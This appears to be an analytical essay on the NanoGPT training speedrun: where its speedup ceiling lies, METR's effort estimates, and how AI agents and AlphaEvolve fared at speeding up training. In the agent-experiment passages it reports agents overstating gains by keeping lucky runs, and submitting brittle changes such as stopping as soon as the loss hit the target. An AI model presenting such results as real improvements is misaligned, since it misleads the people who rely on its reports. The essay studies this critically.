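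Some permitted changes affect the test more than the training. The rules allow any sequence length at validation, as long as the result is still a valid probability model of language. Two records set in September 2025 included longer attention windows for validation, among other changes. The extra context makes the text easier to predict, so the model can reach 3.28 with less training.

The measured speedup also depends on what is timed. By October 2025 the record was 2.345 minutes, excluding the first compilation, which took about 7 minutes. If compilation were timed, doubling the speed of training would make the whole process only about 1.14 times faster.

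A small tolerance in the target loss can save about as much time as a new record does. Jordan learned that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had a mean loss of 3.281, just over the limit. He let them stand because he thought his own change to the 8-bit settings had caused the excess. At the rate djdumpling measured in 2026, lowering the loss by 0.001 takes about eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, while djdumpling's submission that year saved only about 0.6 seconds.

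### Problems with proved limits

For some problems, the minimum can be proved instead of estimated. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) explains the proof for sorting by comparison. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, where n! = 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × n. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k orders. A program that always sorts correctly therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

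Sorting a million items takes at least about 18.49 million comparisons. Mergesort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs at most about 18.95 million. That is only 2.5% above the minimum, and no future discovery can widen the gap.

The proof also depends on the rules, because it applies only to programs that learn the order by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers in a limited range, a program can instead count how often each value occurs and write the values out in order. Sherry and Thompson (2021) estimate in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that this method takes about 4n steps, or 4 million for a million items.

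Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each made up of methods for the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its running time grew more slowly with the size of the problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously, typically because a problem that once took exponential time became manageable.

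Progress has slowed since the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already be optimal, but that researchers may also have found the easy improvements first or turned to approximate methods. They did not count how many algorithm families had reached their limit.

In a thesis that Thompson supervised, Liu compared the best algorithm in each of the 113 families with the best proved lower bound and found that 64% were already optimal. In another 15%, the remaining gap grew more slowly than the size of the problem. The share of families that improved in a decade fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s, which fits the idea that many could not be improved further.

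Her 64% does not carry over to training, though. Textbook problems have exact answers and have been studied for decades, and 15% of the lower bounds rely on unproved conjectures. "Optimal" also refers only to how running time grows with problem size, so an optimal algorithm could still become ten times faster at every size. The speedrun's 35-fold gain would not count as an improvement by that standard, because the contest has only one size.

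Even matrix multiplication has no known useful lower bound. Liu lists only the trivial one, that a program must read its input. Some methods need far fewer operations than the usual one when the matrices are extremely large, but Sherry and Thompson note that their huge fixed overhead makes them impractical. The six FLOP per parameter per token in the speedrun calculation therefore reflect common practice, not a proved minimum.

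An algorithm can also be optimal for decades before anyone proves it. Sequence alignment means finding the fewest single-character edits that turn one string into another. A method whose running time grows with the square of the strings' length has existed since 1968. In 2015, two teams showed that this growth rate is essentially the best possible, assuming a conjecture that is still unproved.

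## Can the ceiling be read from the way gains slow down?

The NanoGPT speedrun's records do not yet show where its ceiling lies. Curves with very different limits fit the records about equally well. Progress can also slow because contributors have run out of familiar ideas, even if training could still be made much faster.

### Fitting a curve with a floor

When people keep working on one task, each further hour usually brings a smaller gain. A plot of training time against effort then falls steeply at first and flattens later. To estimate where it will level out, an analyst can fit this formula:

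T(h) = T_min + c × h^(−b)

T is the training time after h units of effort, and T_min is the floor, the shortest time the task allows. c sets the size of the gap between T and the floor, and b sets how quickly that gap shrinks as effort grows. If b is 1, doubling the effort halves the gap. The ceiling is the starting time divided by T_min.

The analyst assumes a floor, subtracts it from each record time, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the remainder against the logarithm of the effort. Repeating this with other floors shows which one leaves the smallest errors.

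Jordan lists ten records from November 2024 to January 2025, running from 5.03 minutes (record 12) to 2.933 minutes (record 21). Using the record number as the measure of effort, three different floors give these results:

| Assumed floor | Fitted b | Average error, records 12–21 | Predicted time for record 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.0% | 47 s |
| 1 minute | 1.36 | 1.2% | 80 s |
| 2 minutes | 2.18 | 1.8% | 123 s |

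The fits' average errors differ by less than one percentage point, although a one-minute floor implies a speedup ceiling of 45-fold and a two-minute floor implies 22.5-fold. Jordan's change to the timing rules after record 21 made the same code 2.2% slower, which is more than the difference in average error between any two of these fits.

Record 77, set in March 2026, took 86 seconds. The curve that fit best in January 2025 would have predicted 47 seconds. The record was also 34 seconds below the supposed two-minute floor.

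The one-minute floor gave the best prediction, but that is weak evidence for it. A 69-second floor would have done better, missing record 77 by less than a second, and a curve with no floor also passes through record 77 if b drops to 0.55 after record 21. For record 82, which took about 82 seconds, the curve with the 69-second floor gives 84 seconds and the one without a floor gives 83. That difference is too small to tell the curves apart, because switching machines alone can change a time by several seconds. They separate clearly only much later, reaching 75 seconds with the floor and 59 without it at record 150.

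The way the contest records times adds another source of error. METR explains that because machines differ, a contributor first reruns the standing record, then measures how much faster the new code is on the same machine. The maintainer subtracts that difference from the official time. In one case, the standing record had an official time of 86.10 seconds. On the contributor's machine it took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22, so the new official time was 86.10 − 0.52 = 85.58 seconds. Any error in a measured difference carries over into every later record.

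Older contests have longer histories, but some did not hold the hardware fixed. A floor fitted to the falling costs in DawnBench, the image-classifier contest from the 2010s, would have depended on future chip and cloud rental prices as much as on the training method.

### What counts as a unit of effort

Records are easy to count, but they take very different amounts of work. One contributor told METR that his first record took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the code and the submission process, and that his last took about ten minutes.

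An online analysis of the speedrun plotted training time against record number on logarithmic scales. It found a slope of −0.80 in the early records and −0.53 in the later ones, with the change at record 12, which switched to FlexAttention. Doubling the number of records cuts the time by 43% at the first slope and by 31% at the second. The result depends on how the records are grouped, since records 12 to 21 alone have a slope of about −1.

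A floor could cause a break like this. In the formula above, the slope at any point on such a plot is:

−b × (1 − T_min/T)

The slope therefore gets shallower as T approaches the floor. If b had stayed at 0.80, a slope of −0.53 would put the floor at about a third of the current time, or roughly one minute for a three-minute record. But with a one-minute floor, the slope should have kept getting shallower, from −0.64 at record 12 to −0.24 at record 77. The analysis instead found that the later slope stayed steady.

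More likely, contributors had used up the methods they could borrow. METR estimates that a change imported from a paper or library took about 2 hours of work for each 1% gain, and that an invented change took roughly eight times as long. Once contributors had added most of the quick imports missing from Karpathy's baseline, progress would have slowed even if training time were still far above its floor.

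Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used two other measures of effort: lines of code in the program, and stars that users had given the project on GitHub, the site that hosts it. Stars track public interest more than work. Lines of code are a closer measure of work but can still mislead badly. Record 43 came from a one-line change that took about five hours, most of it spent tuning, and some records removed code by dropping parts of the model. Kwa did not think the contest had reached an absolute ceiling, because two more improvements had appeared within a week, although improvements had become smaller and taken more code.

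### METR's estimate in working hours

In July 2026, METR published an estimate of the hours of human work behind the speedrun. METR interviewed two contributors who together had set 25 of the 82 records, and asked them in detail about six records.

| Record | Gain | Reported hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
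| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 34, the contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours looking for a promising idea and then 3 to 5 hours tuning it. Record 58 came from about three days of trying some 30 ideas, nearly all of which failed.

To cover the other records, METR gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, the code changes, discussions and timing logs for each one. METR asked the model how long a single experienced engineer would have needed, starting from the previous record's code. It requested separate estimates of the hours spent on research, implementation and experimentation, and warned the model that a finished solution makes the work look easier than it was. The model's estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% gain.

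These answers were too low for the six records that METR could check. For record 46, the model estimated about 7 hours, but the contributor reported 40, much of it spent reading about batch sizes. Across all six, the contributors reported 1.58 times as many hours as the model estimated, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by that factor.

The corrected total is about 1,650 hours from May 2024 to April 2026, or about $250,000 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. The correction factor is uncertain because it is based on only six records. METR's 95% interval for it runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that range alone would put the total between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours.

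METR finds that further gains abruptly became harder around record 19, after about $50,000 of work. Before that, each 1% gain took less than an hour and a half of work, or around $200. Afterward, each 1% took about 16 hours, or $2,500, and this stayed roughly constant while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. At that rate, halving the time takes about 1,100 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work for one person.

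METR had expected the cost to keep rising. It compares its result with a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is the speed of training, R is research effort, and β measures how much harder each proportional gain becomes as speed increases. If β were 1, a 1% gain would take twice as much research effort after the speed had doubled. METR saw almost no change in the effort needed over roughly one doubling, so its estimate of β is close to 0. The two contributors suggested that improvements in their tools and intuition had roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

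Taken at face value, these hours are evidence against a nearby floor. In the curve-fitting formula with no floor, the hours needed for the next 1% grow in proportion to the total hours so far, so they would have risen fivefold between record 19 and record 82. With a one-minute floor, they would have risen about 13-fold. They stayed constant instead, so the formula may have the wrong shape for this period.

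But the effort may appear constant because of how METR estimated the hours. The model's estimates for individual records were almost unrelated to the size of the gain or the record's position in the series. METR points out that the estimates varied by about 8 hours either way, so the model was not simply repeating one number. If much of that variation was random, though, the average would still be flat, however the true effort changed. METR calls the conclusion very weak.

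### Effort that leaves no record

The estimate also misses some of the work. In its April 2026 analysis, METR had already warned that the public history directly shows only ideas that succeeded. The July estimate counts failed attempts that led up to a successful record, but it has no figures for people who tried and never set one. METR is somewhat reassured that a few contributors produced most of the speedup, which makes it less likely that many such people are missing from the estimate.

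Even the successful contributors spent time on the work that they did not attribute to particular records. One told METR that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them with others. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records METR asked about.

METR also did not count the hours outside researchers had spent on the published papers that three of those six records drew on. It left out computing costs too, which were small by comparison. Each of the two contributors had used about $3,000 to $4,000 of chip time across all his records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas.

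Adding the missing hours would raise the estimated effort for each 1% gain. It would change the shape of the curve only if the missing share had grown or shrunk over time, and METR has no data on that. If failed attempts became more common as the record fell, the true effort per 1% gain rose even though the estimate stayed flat.

METR doubts that each 1% improvement would keep taking the same amount of work over a wider range. At 16 hours per 1%, another 7,000 hours of work would take the record from 82 seconds to 1 second. We can't tell from the records between 3 and 1.5 minutes whether 1 second is possible.

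### When the searcher stops before the task does

Some of these problems disappear when the researcher is a program, because the resources it uses can be measured as it works. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that claims about AI accelerating its own development rest on weak data, and calls for targeted experiments.

METR ran one such experiment on the speedrun. It started six AI agents from record 78, which had an official time of 85.56 seconds, and gave each access to 32 H100s. Each agent's run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including chip time and model use. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked. METR told them to try ideas with a few training runs and to confirm the promising ones with eight.

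Afterwards, METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. Much of the apparent progress turned out to be luck, because an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will often pick one that merely had a good run. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but their final programs were no faster than the starting one. The newer GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

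The older agents levelled off almost at once. The newer agents' gains kept growing as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 added about as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000. Someone who looked only at these curves might conclude that record 78 was close to the limit.

Other contributors showed that it was not. By June 2026 they had taken the official record 6.8% below the agents' starting point, and Recursive's automated system, which Wang reported on, then cut it by another 3%. So some of the later gains came from an automated system, at a stage where METR's agents might well have stalled. A closer comparison would need to account for how much Recursive spent.

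METR explains the agents' slowdown with an "apple-picking" model. Each agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, like a picker who reaches only the lower branches. The agent finds those quickly and then slows down, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. People who take over can still find the rest. In this model, the training time at which an agent's progress levels off depends on the agent's abilities, and could be far above the shortest possible time.

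The programs are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. Opus 4.8 got most of its validated gain from shortening the training schedule and giving a larger share of the steps to the final stage, which uses longer contexts. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes for METR and described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked a faster data loader that GPT-5.5 had written after studying its own timing logs. He would have accepted changes accounting for about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He rejected some others as brittle, such as stopping as soon as the loss reached the target.

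To compare agents with people, METR calculates an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent's gain equals what the same money would have bought in human work. It was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1% gain, and $120 if they needed $1,000.

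Starting agents from an old record would be a cleaner test, because people's later progress from the same point is already known. METR tried this with record 12, the five-minute program from November 2024, but the models' training data had included information about later records. Opus 4.7 introduced value embeddings, the change behind record 14, as a "known" improvement, so METR left these runs out of its results. It found no sign that any of the models had been trained on information about the records after number 78.

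People can stall as well. During the speedrun's plateau in the first half of 2025, an analyst who plotted the record by date would have put the floor just below three minutes. Contributors began to beat that time soon afterward.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes most of the improvements that ended this plateau to its author, who did not work in AI and had been studying language models in his free time for about six months. He looked for oddities in what the trained model had learned and worked backwards from them, instead of starting from published papers. Much of the apparent saturation therefore ended because one newcomer searched differently.

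Plotting progress against hours worked would shorten that plateau if few people were working on the task at the time. METR's hours don't show how many were, because its method assigns work to records, so a long stretch of failed attempts by people who then gave up would add almost nothing to the total. Judging from a slowdown how close a task is to its limit would require a log of all attempts, including the failed ones.

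## Why would part of training run out of improvements before the whole?

People who may change only part of a training method will usually run out of improvements sooner than people who may change all of it. But one stage of a longer process can keep getting faster long after the whole process has almost stopped speeding up. The NanoGPT speedrun is a part of frontier training (the training of the most capable models) in both of these senses.

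### An exchange about subsets

Around the end of 2025, the speedrun's record was 1.92 minutes. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on the forum LessWrong, Kwa took the shrinking gains as some evidence against a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems would speed up AI progress by improving AI software on unchanged hardware.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Kwa had not allowed for the contest's ceiling. He had a "very strong prior" (a belief held before seeing the evidence) that "any small subset of frontier model training" would reach diminishing returns much sooner than the whole. Anyone who extrapolates from such a task should at least estimate its ceiling first.

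Kwa replied that the speedrun covers more of training than it seems to. The 53 improvements up to then had changed the optimiser, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), attention, other parts of the architecture, number formats, settings such as the learning rate, the efficiency of the code, and the version of PyTorch. He saw scale and data as the main remaining differences from frontier training.

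METR later found a similarly wide range of improvements in the first 77 records. Early records came mostly from changes to the architecture. Contributors then focused on the attention mechanism and on dividing work among the chips, and more recently on the optimiser and on kernels, the low-level programs that run on each chip.

Although the training text was fixed, the way the program used it could still be improved. A single document can run to 70,000 tokens, over a quarter of the 262,144 tokens in a training step at the time, so one long document could dominate an update. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that the program instead gives each chip the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 documents, so every step draws on at least 128 documents.

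Kwa doubted that frontier developers are where the speedrun began. If they were, he guessed, they might expect its early 15-fold speedup and a further gain from scale, for perhaps 100-fold in all. But he saw the speedrun's starting point as a 300-line program written more for readability than speed. He added that the industry has needed about five times more computing power and three times more labour each year to sustain threefold yearly gains in efficiency. If plenty of easy improvements were left, much smaller increases should have been enough.

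Kwa and Habryka therefore disagree mainly about how much freedom the contest's rules take away, and how much that freedom is worth.

### More freedom cannot lower the ceiling

Let A be the set of methods that a contest permits, and T(m) the training time with method m. Suppose another contest keeps the same target, hardware and clock but permits a larger set, B, that includes everything in A. Then:

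min T(m) over B ≤ min T(m) over A

The fastest method allowed in the narrower contest is also allowed in the wider one, so the maximum speedup from the same baseline is at least as large in the wider contest. As a small example, the unofficial 2.77-minute speedrun beat the record at the time by splitting text into tokens differently.

The ceilings could be equal, since one is only "at least as high" as the other. For example, a rule that let entrants rename the variables in their code would enlarge B without helping them. The inequality is also only about where progress ends, so we can't infer from it how soon progress slows. People with more options may spend months on bad ones, and they can be sure of keeping up with the narrower contest only if they know which options to ignore.

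The comparison fails if the contests measure different things, such as steps on the speedrun's optimiser-only track and seconds on the main one. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs on the optimiser track and cut the number of steps to 2,930, which is 2% below the human baseline of 2,990. If the new optimiser made each step 3% slower, training would take longer on the main track. A narrow contest scored in steps could therefore show larger gains than a wide one scored in seconds.

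A company that trains a frontier model wants a different result from the speedrun's and uses far more than eight chips, so the best speedrun program isn't among its options. Strictly speaking, then, frontier training doesn't contain the speedrun, and we can't use the inequality to compare them. Habryka's prior rests on a looser idea, that developers who can change more kinds of things have more ways to improve. A simple model can show what follows from that idea.

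### Adding independent margins

Call each kind of thing that researchers may change a margin, such as the optimiser or the number format. Suppose that h hours of work on one margin bring a gain, in natural logarithms of speed, of:

g × (1 − e^(−h/τ))

Here g is the most the margin can ever yield, and τ sets how quickly it runs out. After τ hours, researchers have found 63% of the gain. Now suppose there are k such margins, their gains multiply, and researchers spread H hours evenly over them. Each margin gets H/k hours, and the total log gain is:

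G = k × g × (1 − e^(−H/(kτ)))

At first, G grows by g/τ per hour whatever k is, because having k times as many margins exactly offsets spending 1/k of the time on each. The plateau, k × g, and the time it takes to get near it are both proportional to the number of margins.

For example, suppose each margin can double the training speed, so g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and τ is 100 hours.

| Hours of work | Speedup with 1 margin | Speedup with 10 margins |
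|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07× | 1.07× |
| 100 | 1.55× | 1.93× |
| 300 | 1.93× | 6.0× |
| 1,000 | 2.00× | 80× |
| 3,000 | 2.00× | 725× |
| Ceiling | 2× | 1,024× |

After ten hours of work, the two tasks are indistinguishable. After 300 hours, the next 1% gain takes 34 hours on the task with one margin and about 2 hours on the task with ten margins.

Habryka expected this pattern. It also weakens Kwa's argument based on the industry's growing inputs. In the model, the early pace depends on g and τ but not on k, so progress can be slow and expensive even when the plateau is very far away.

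How much sooner the narrow task runs out of improvements depends on what it omits. Kwa's list has eight kinds of change, and adding scale and data makes ten. If all ten were equal margins like those above, the ceiling would be a 2^8 = 256-fold speedup for the speedrun and a 1,024-fold speedup for frontier training. Researchers would find 90% of the log gain after about 1,840 hours in the speedrun and 2,300 hours in frontier training, a difference too small to count as "much quicker". But if scale and data could each speed up training 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings each, the speedrun's eight doublings would be less than a third of the total of 28. Habryka's prior therefore holds only if the speedrun omits either a few very large margins or a great many ordinary ones.

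Real margins also run out at different rates, which can reverse the order in which tasks slow down. For example, a narrow contest might have one margin that can double the speed, with a τ of 1,000 hours. A wider contest might have the same margin and another that can increase the speed eightfold, with a τ of only 50 hours.

Entrants to the wider contest would work on the fast margin first. After about 200 hours, their training would be 7.7 times faster than at the start, but their pace of improvement would have dropped 60-fold. The narrow contest would still be improving at about 80% of its original pace. On a chart, the wider contest would seem to be running out of improvements and the narrow one would not, even though the wider contest would be far ahead and have the higher ceiling. So even when one task permits everything another does, it is safer to claim that it has a higher ceiling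 than that it will run out of improvements later.

The example also shows why researchers would not divide their hours evenly among parts of training that offer unequal gains. They would work on the part where the next hour brings the most improvement, and move on when that part gets harder to improve. The shift that METR found, from architecture through attention to optimisers and kernels, fits this behaviour, but new libraries or new contributors with different skills could also have caused it.

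### When improvements interact

The model treats each gain as worth the same regardless of what else has changed, but many improvements overlap. For instance, all improvements that keep the chips busier reduce the same idle time. In the three-minute record, removing all idle time would have made training at most 2.6 times as fast. Ten engineering improvements might each double the speed on their own, but together they could not make training 1,024 times as fast.

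Even moderate overlap between margins greatly limits the total speedup. Suppose the first margin brings one doubling and each further margin brings only 80% as many doublings as the one before. Ten margins then give 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... ≈ 4.5 doublings, a 22-fold speedup. However many margins are added, the total can't exceed five doublings, or 32-fold. A task with ten margins could still be sped up far more than a task with one, but another ten would add little.

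Other improvements work only in combination. In djdumpling's speedrun submission of May 2026, the new attention correction saved time only by allowing a shorter schedule, which would have missed the target without it. Neither change would have produced a record if the rules had allowed changes only to the schedule or only to the architecture. When improvements combine like this, adding up the gains from several narrow contests underestimates the gain possible in a single contest that covers them all.

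Nobody knows which kind of interaction is more common in frontier training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an estimate that better algorithms have made models roughly 22,000 times more efficient, and lists interactions between algorithmic advances as underexplored. If improvements mostly overlap, the extra freedom at the frontier may raise the limit only modestly. If combinations matter more, small tasks could be a poor guide because they exclude one of the two improvements in many useful pairs.

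### One stage among several

A part can also be a stage in a sequence, with its own clock. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one stage on the whole process. If the stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the speedup of the whole is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a stage that takes 5% of the training time becomes 1,000 times faster, the total time falls to 0.95 + 0.00005 of the original, so training as a whole becomes about 1.05 times faster. Removing the stage altogether would add almost nothing to that speedup.

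A programmer commenting under another of Kwa's notes used to spend about 2% of working time on a certain kind of software test, writing around 50 a month, and then adopted a tool that could generate a million a month. The programmer estimated the resulting productivity gain at about 2%, which is also the most that Amdahl's law allows.

The same law explains why doubling the peak speed of the speedrun's output layer lowered the three-minute record's calculated minimum time only from 78 to 68 seconds.

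With several stages, the formula becomes:

1/S = p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + ...

The speedup of the whole always lies between those of its slowest-improving and fastest-improving stages. It can never exceed the best of them, whereas a contest with more freedom always has a ceiling at least as high as a narrower one. An invented development process shows how far a single fixed stage can hold back the rest:

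| Stage | Days before | Speedup | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | 60 | 50× | 1.2 |
| Further training on specific tasks | 30 | 50× | 0.6 |
| Testing by people | 10 | 1× | 10 |
| Whole process | 100 | 8.5× | 11.8 |

If nobody can shorten the testing, the whole process can become at most 10 times faster, however fast the training becomes. The gains also shrink before the process reaches that limit. Making both kinds of training ten times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster, but making them another five times faster speeds it up by only a further factor of 1.6.

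This is consistent with the earlier inequality because the time being measured is different. If two teams both try to shorten the full 100 days, the team that is allowed to change every stage can always match the team that is allowed to change only one. The order reverses only when one team times a single stage and the other times the whole process.

A similar bottleneck appeared in an exercise that Kwa ran at METR. Players simulated doing their own research in 2027 with AI agents that could do tasks that take a human 200 hours. Kwa judged that research went about three times faster. He also thought that collecting data from people, running machine-learning experiments and getting feedback from colleagues might then take up the vast majority of project time. If the agents could not shorten these steps at all, a threefold speedup means that the steps took at most a third of the project time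 without agents. The threefold figure is Kwa's informed guess, because he decided during the game which tasks the agents would complete.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work in each stage stays the same. Researchers can get around its limit by shifting work to the stages that have become faster. Under the law, making software engineering ten times faster would double the pace of AI research only if engineering had taken at least 56% of the time. Kwa considers a doubling plausible even with a smaller share, because researchers with far more engineering available may need fewer large experiments. How far they can substitute engineering for experiments is an open question, and the limit would still apply if one stage could be neither sped up nor reduced.

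### What kind of part the speedrun is

Habryka's prior is reasonable if working on a "part" of training means that people may change fewer things. The speedrun fixes the training text, and its target and hardware keep the model small. A contest that let people change the data or use larger models could allow much more improvement, if those changes help as much as he supposes.

His prior does not apply to the speedrun, because the speedrun covers only one stage of training. That stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and companies do much else before they have a finished system. METR's list of open problems in interpreting the speedrun includes how faster pretraining would combine with the other parts of AI research.

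Because of these two differences, the speedrun's slowdown may make frontier pretraining look closer to its limit than it is, but large gains in pretraining may do little to speed up AI development as a whole. Suppose pretraining takes 60% of a company's development time and could become 1,000 times faster, compared with the speedrun's 35-fold gain so far. If the other stages took as long as before, development as a whole would become only 2.5 times faster.

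## Do narrower tasks in fact run out of gains sooner?

The few measured cases do not show that narrower tasks run out of gains sooner. In 2025 an automated system made a piece of Google's training code 23% faster, although experts had already tuned it. In 2026 the speedrun's optimiser-only track improved about as quickly as its open track. But large gains on narrow tasks have so far brought much smaller gains to the processes that contain them.

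### A single computation

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds further changes on the versions that score well. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe using it on a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main language model.

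The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. To multiply two n × n matrices with t × t tiles, the chip reads about 2n³/t numbers from its slower main memory. For n = 4,096, that is 1.07 billion numbers with 128 × 128 tiles and half as many with 256 × 256 tiles, while the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Bigger tiles therefore save time until they no longer fit, and the best size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices.

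Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule repeatedly and timed each version on Google's TPU chips. It used half of the matrix shapes for the search and the other half to check that the new rule generalized.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Together, these figures imply what share of the training time, p, the kernel used to take. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 18.7% of its former time, so:

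p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, which gives p ≈ 5.3%

This is a rough estimate. If the 1% is rounded, the true saving could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the share from 2.7% to 8%. The 23% is also an average over many matrix shapes, and a real training run may use some of them much more than others.

With the kernel taking 5.3% of training time, eliminating that time would have made training only 1.056 times as fast. AlphaEvolve has already achieved part of that gain, so further work on this kernel can speed up training by at most another 4.5%.

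Changing the tile size doesn't change the amount of arithmetic, so it can speed up the kernel only by bringing it closer to the chip's peak speed. If the kernel had been running at 60% of peak, for example, the new rule would have raised that to 74%, leaving room for a further speedup of at most 1.36 times. Novikov and colleagues report the gain over the old rule but not the share of peak speed, so how much faster the kernel could still get is unknown.

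Still, experts had evidently left a substantial gain in a very narrow task. One reason may be that tuning a kernel like this used to take several months of engineering work. AlphaEvolve reduced that to days of automated experiments, and faster search makes more gains practical to find.

AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster, although the compiler had already heavily optimised it. The kernel was for a model that Google had already trained and was running at scale. AlphaEvolve made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs 15% faster. In another project, it found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. This was a real gain at that stage of the design, but software used later in the process found the same saving independently, so the change added little to the final chip.

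### The speedrun's optimiser-only track

The optimiser-only track is a broader task than a kernel but much narrower than the open speedrun. Entrants compete to reach the target loss in the fewest steps. They may change the optimiser, the model's initial parameters and settings such as the learning rate, but not the model's architecture or the training data. Most entries start from Muon, so they already include the open contest's largest optimiser improvement.

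In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported on two weeks of work by two AI agents, one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their roughly 10,000 training runs took about 14,000 hours of H200 time, an average of 1.4 chip-hours each. The lowest step count was 3,100 in the first session, before the agents shared their findings, then 3,037 in a later session and 2,930 in the last. People had meanwhile reached 2,990, so the agents' final result took 2% fewer steps.

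Much of this progress came from borrowed ideas. Early on, the Claude agent read the code of the main and medium tracks and listed four techniques to try, including NorMuon, a variant of Muon. Its final program relied heavily on methods people had recently published for the optimiser track. When Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas in a separate session, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Thoroughly removing components and retuning settings saved Claude's final program about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

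People then moved well ahead again. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a comparison of 18 AI models, lists a human record of 2,600 steps by August 2026. The open track's records cover a shorter part of the same period:

| | Optimiser-only track | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| Human or official record in May 2026 | 2,990 steps | 81.8 s |
| Later record | 2,600 steps (by August) | 77.34 s (June) |
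| Reduction | 13% | 5.5% |
| Time between them | About three months | About one month |

The optimiser track's reduction was a little over 4% a month. The open track's was near 5%, but shifting its dates by two weeks would change that figure a lot. Over the three months from March to June, the open record fell by about 10%, or 3.5% a month. The narrower track was therefore not clearly slowing down before the wider one.

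However, taking fewer steps does not always shorten training. Going from 2,990 steps to 2,600 saves time only if each step takes less than 15% longer, and the optimiser track has no time constraint.

The optimiser track is also newer, so its entrants could still borrow techniques from the older, open track. The open track made similarly easy progress in its first months, when contributors added known methods to Karpathy's baseline. A fairer comparison would match the two tracks at the same stage of development, but the records so far do not allow this.

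### How far different agents got

Prime Intellect's later comparison covers 153 runs, measured against a baseline of 3,290 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. That closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record:

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 ≈ 0.82

Fable 5's gains slowed during the run. In the first 24 hours it cut the steps by 280, to 3,010, and it needed another 7.7 days to cut a further 284. After the first day, it cut about an eighth as many steps per day on average. People had gone 126 steps lower than its final count, so the slowdown doesn't show that the task was running out of gains.

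Other agents stopped much earlier. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached only 3,240 steps in 1.6 days, a reduction of 1.5%. Running time explains some of the difference, since runs lasted between 0.6 and 8.7 days. But Kimi K2.7 had already reached 3,240 after 24 hours, when Fable 5 was at 3,010. Both agents faced the same limit on the optimiser track, so the point where each slowed down mainly reflected its own abilities.

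The search conditions also mattered. GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 steps in a 1.1-day run in this comparison. It had reached 2,950 in Prime Intellect's May experiment, where it worked for longer, received occasional instructions from people, and built on the other agent's work and new human records.

Claude Opus 4.8 made a larger gain on the narrower optimiser track, where it cut the number of steps by 8.3%, than on the open track, where it gained roughly 1.5% in METR's experiment. But METR started its agents from a recent record, while the optimiser track's baseline was 27% above the human record, so Opus 4.8 had more known improvements left to find on the optimiser track.

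### A whole small training program

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task before release. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

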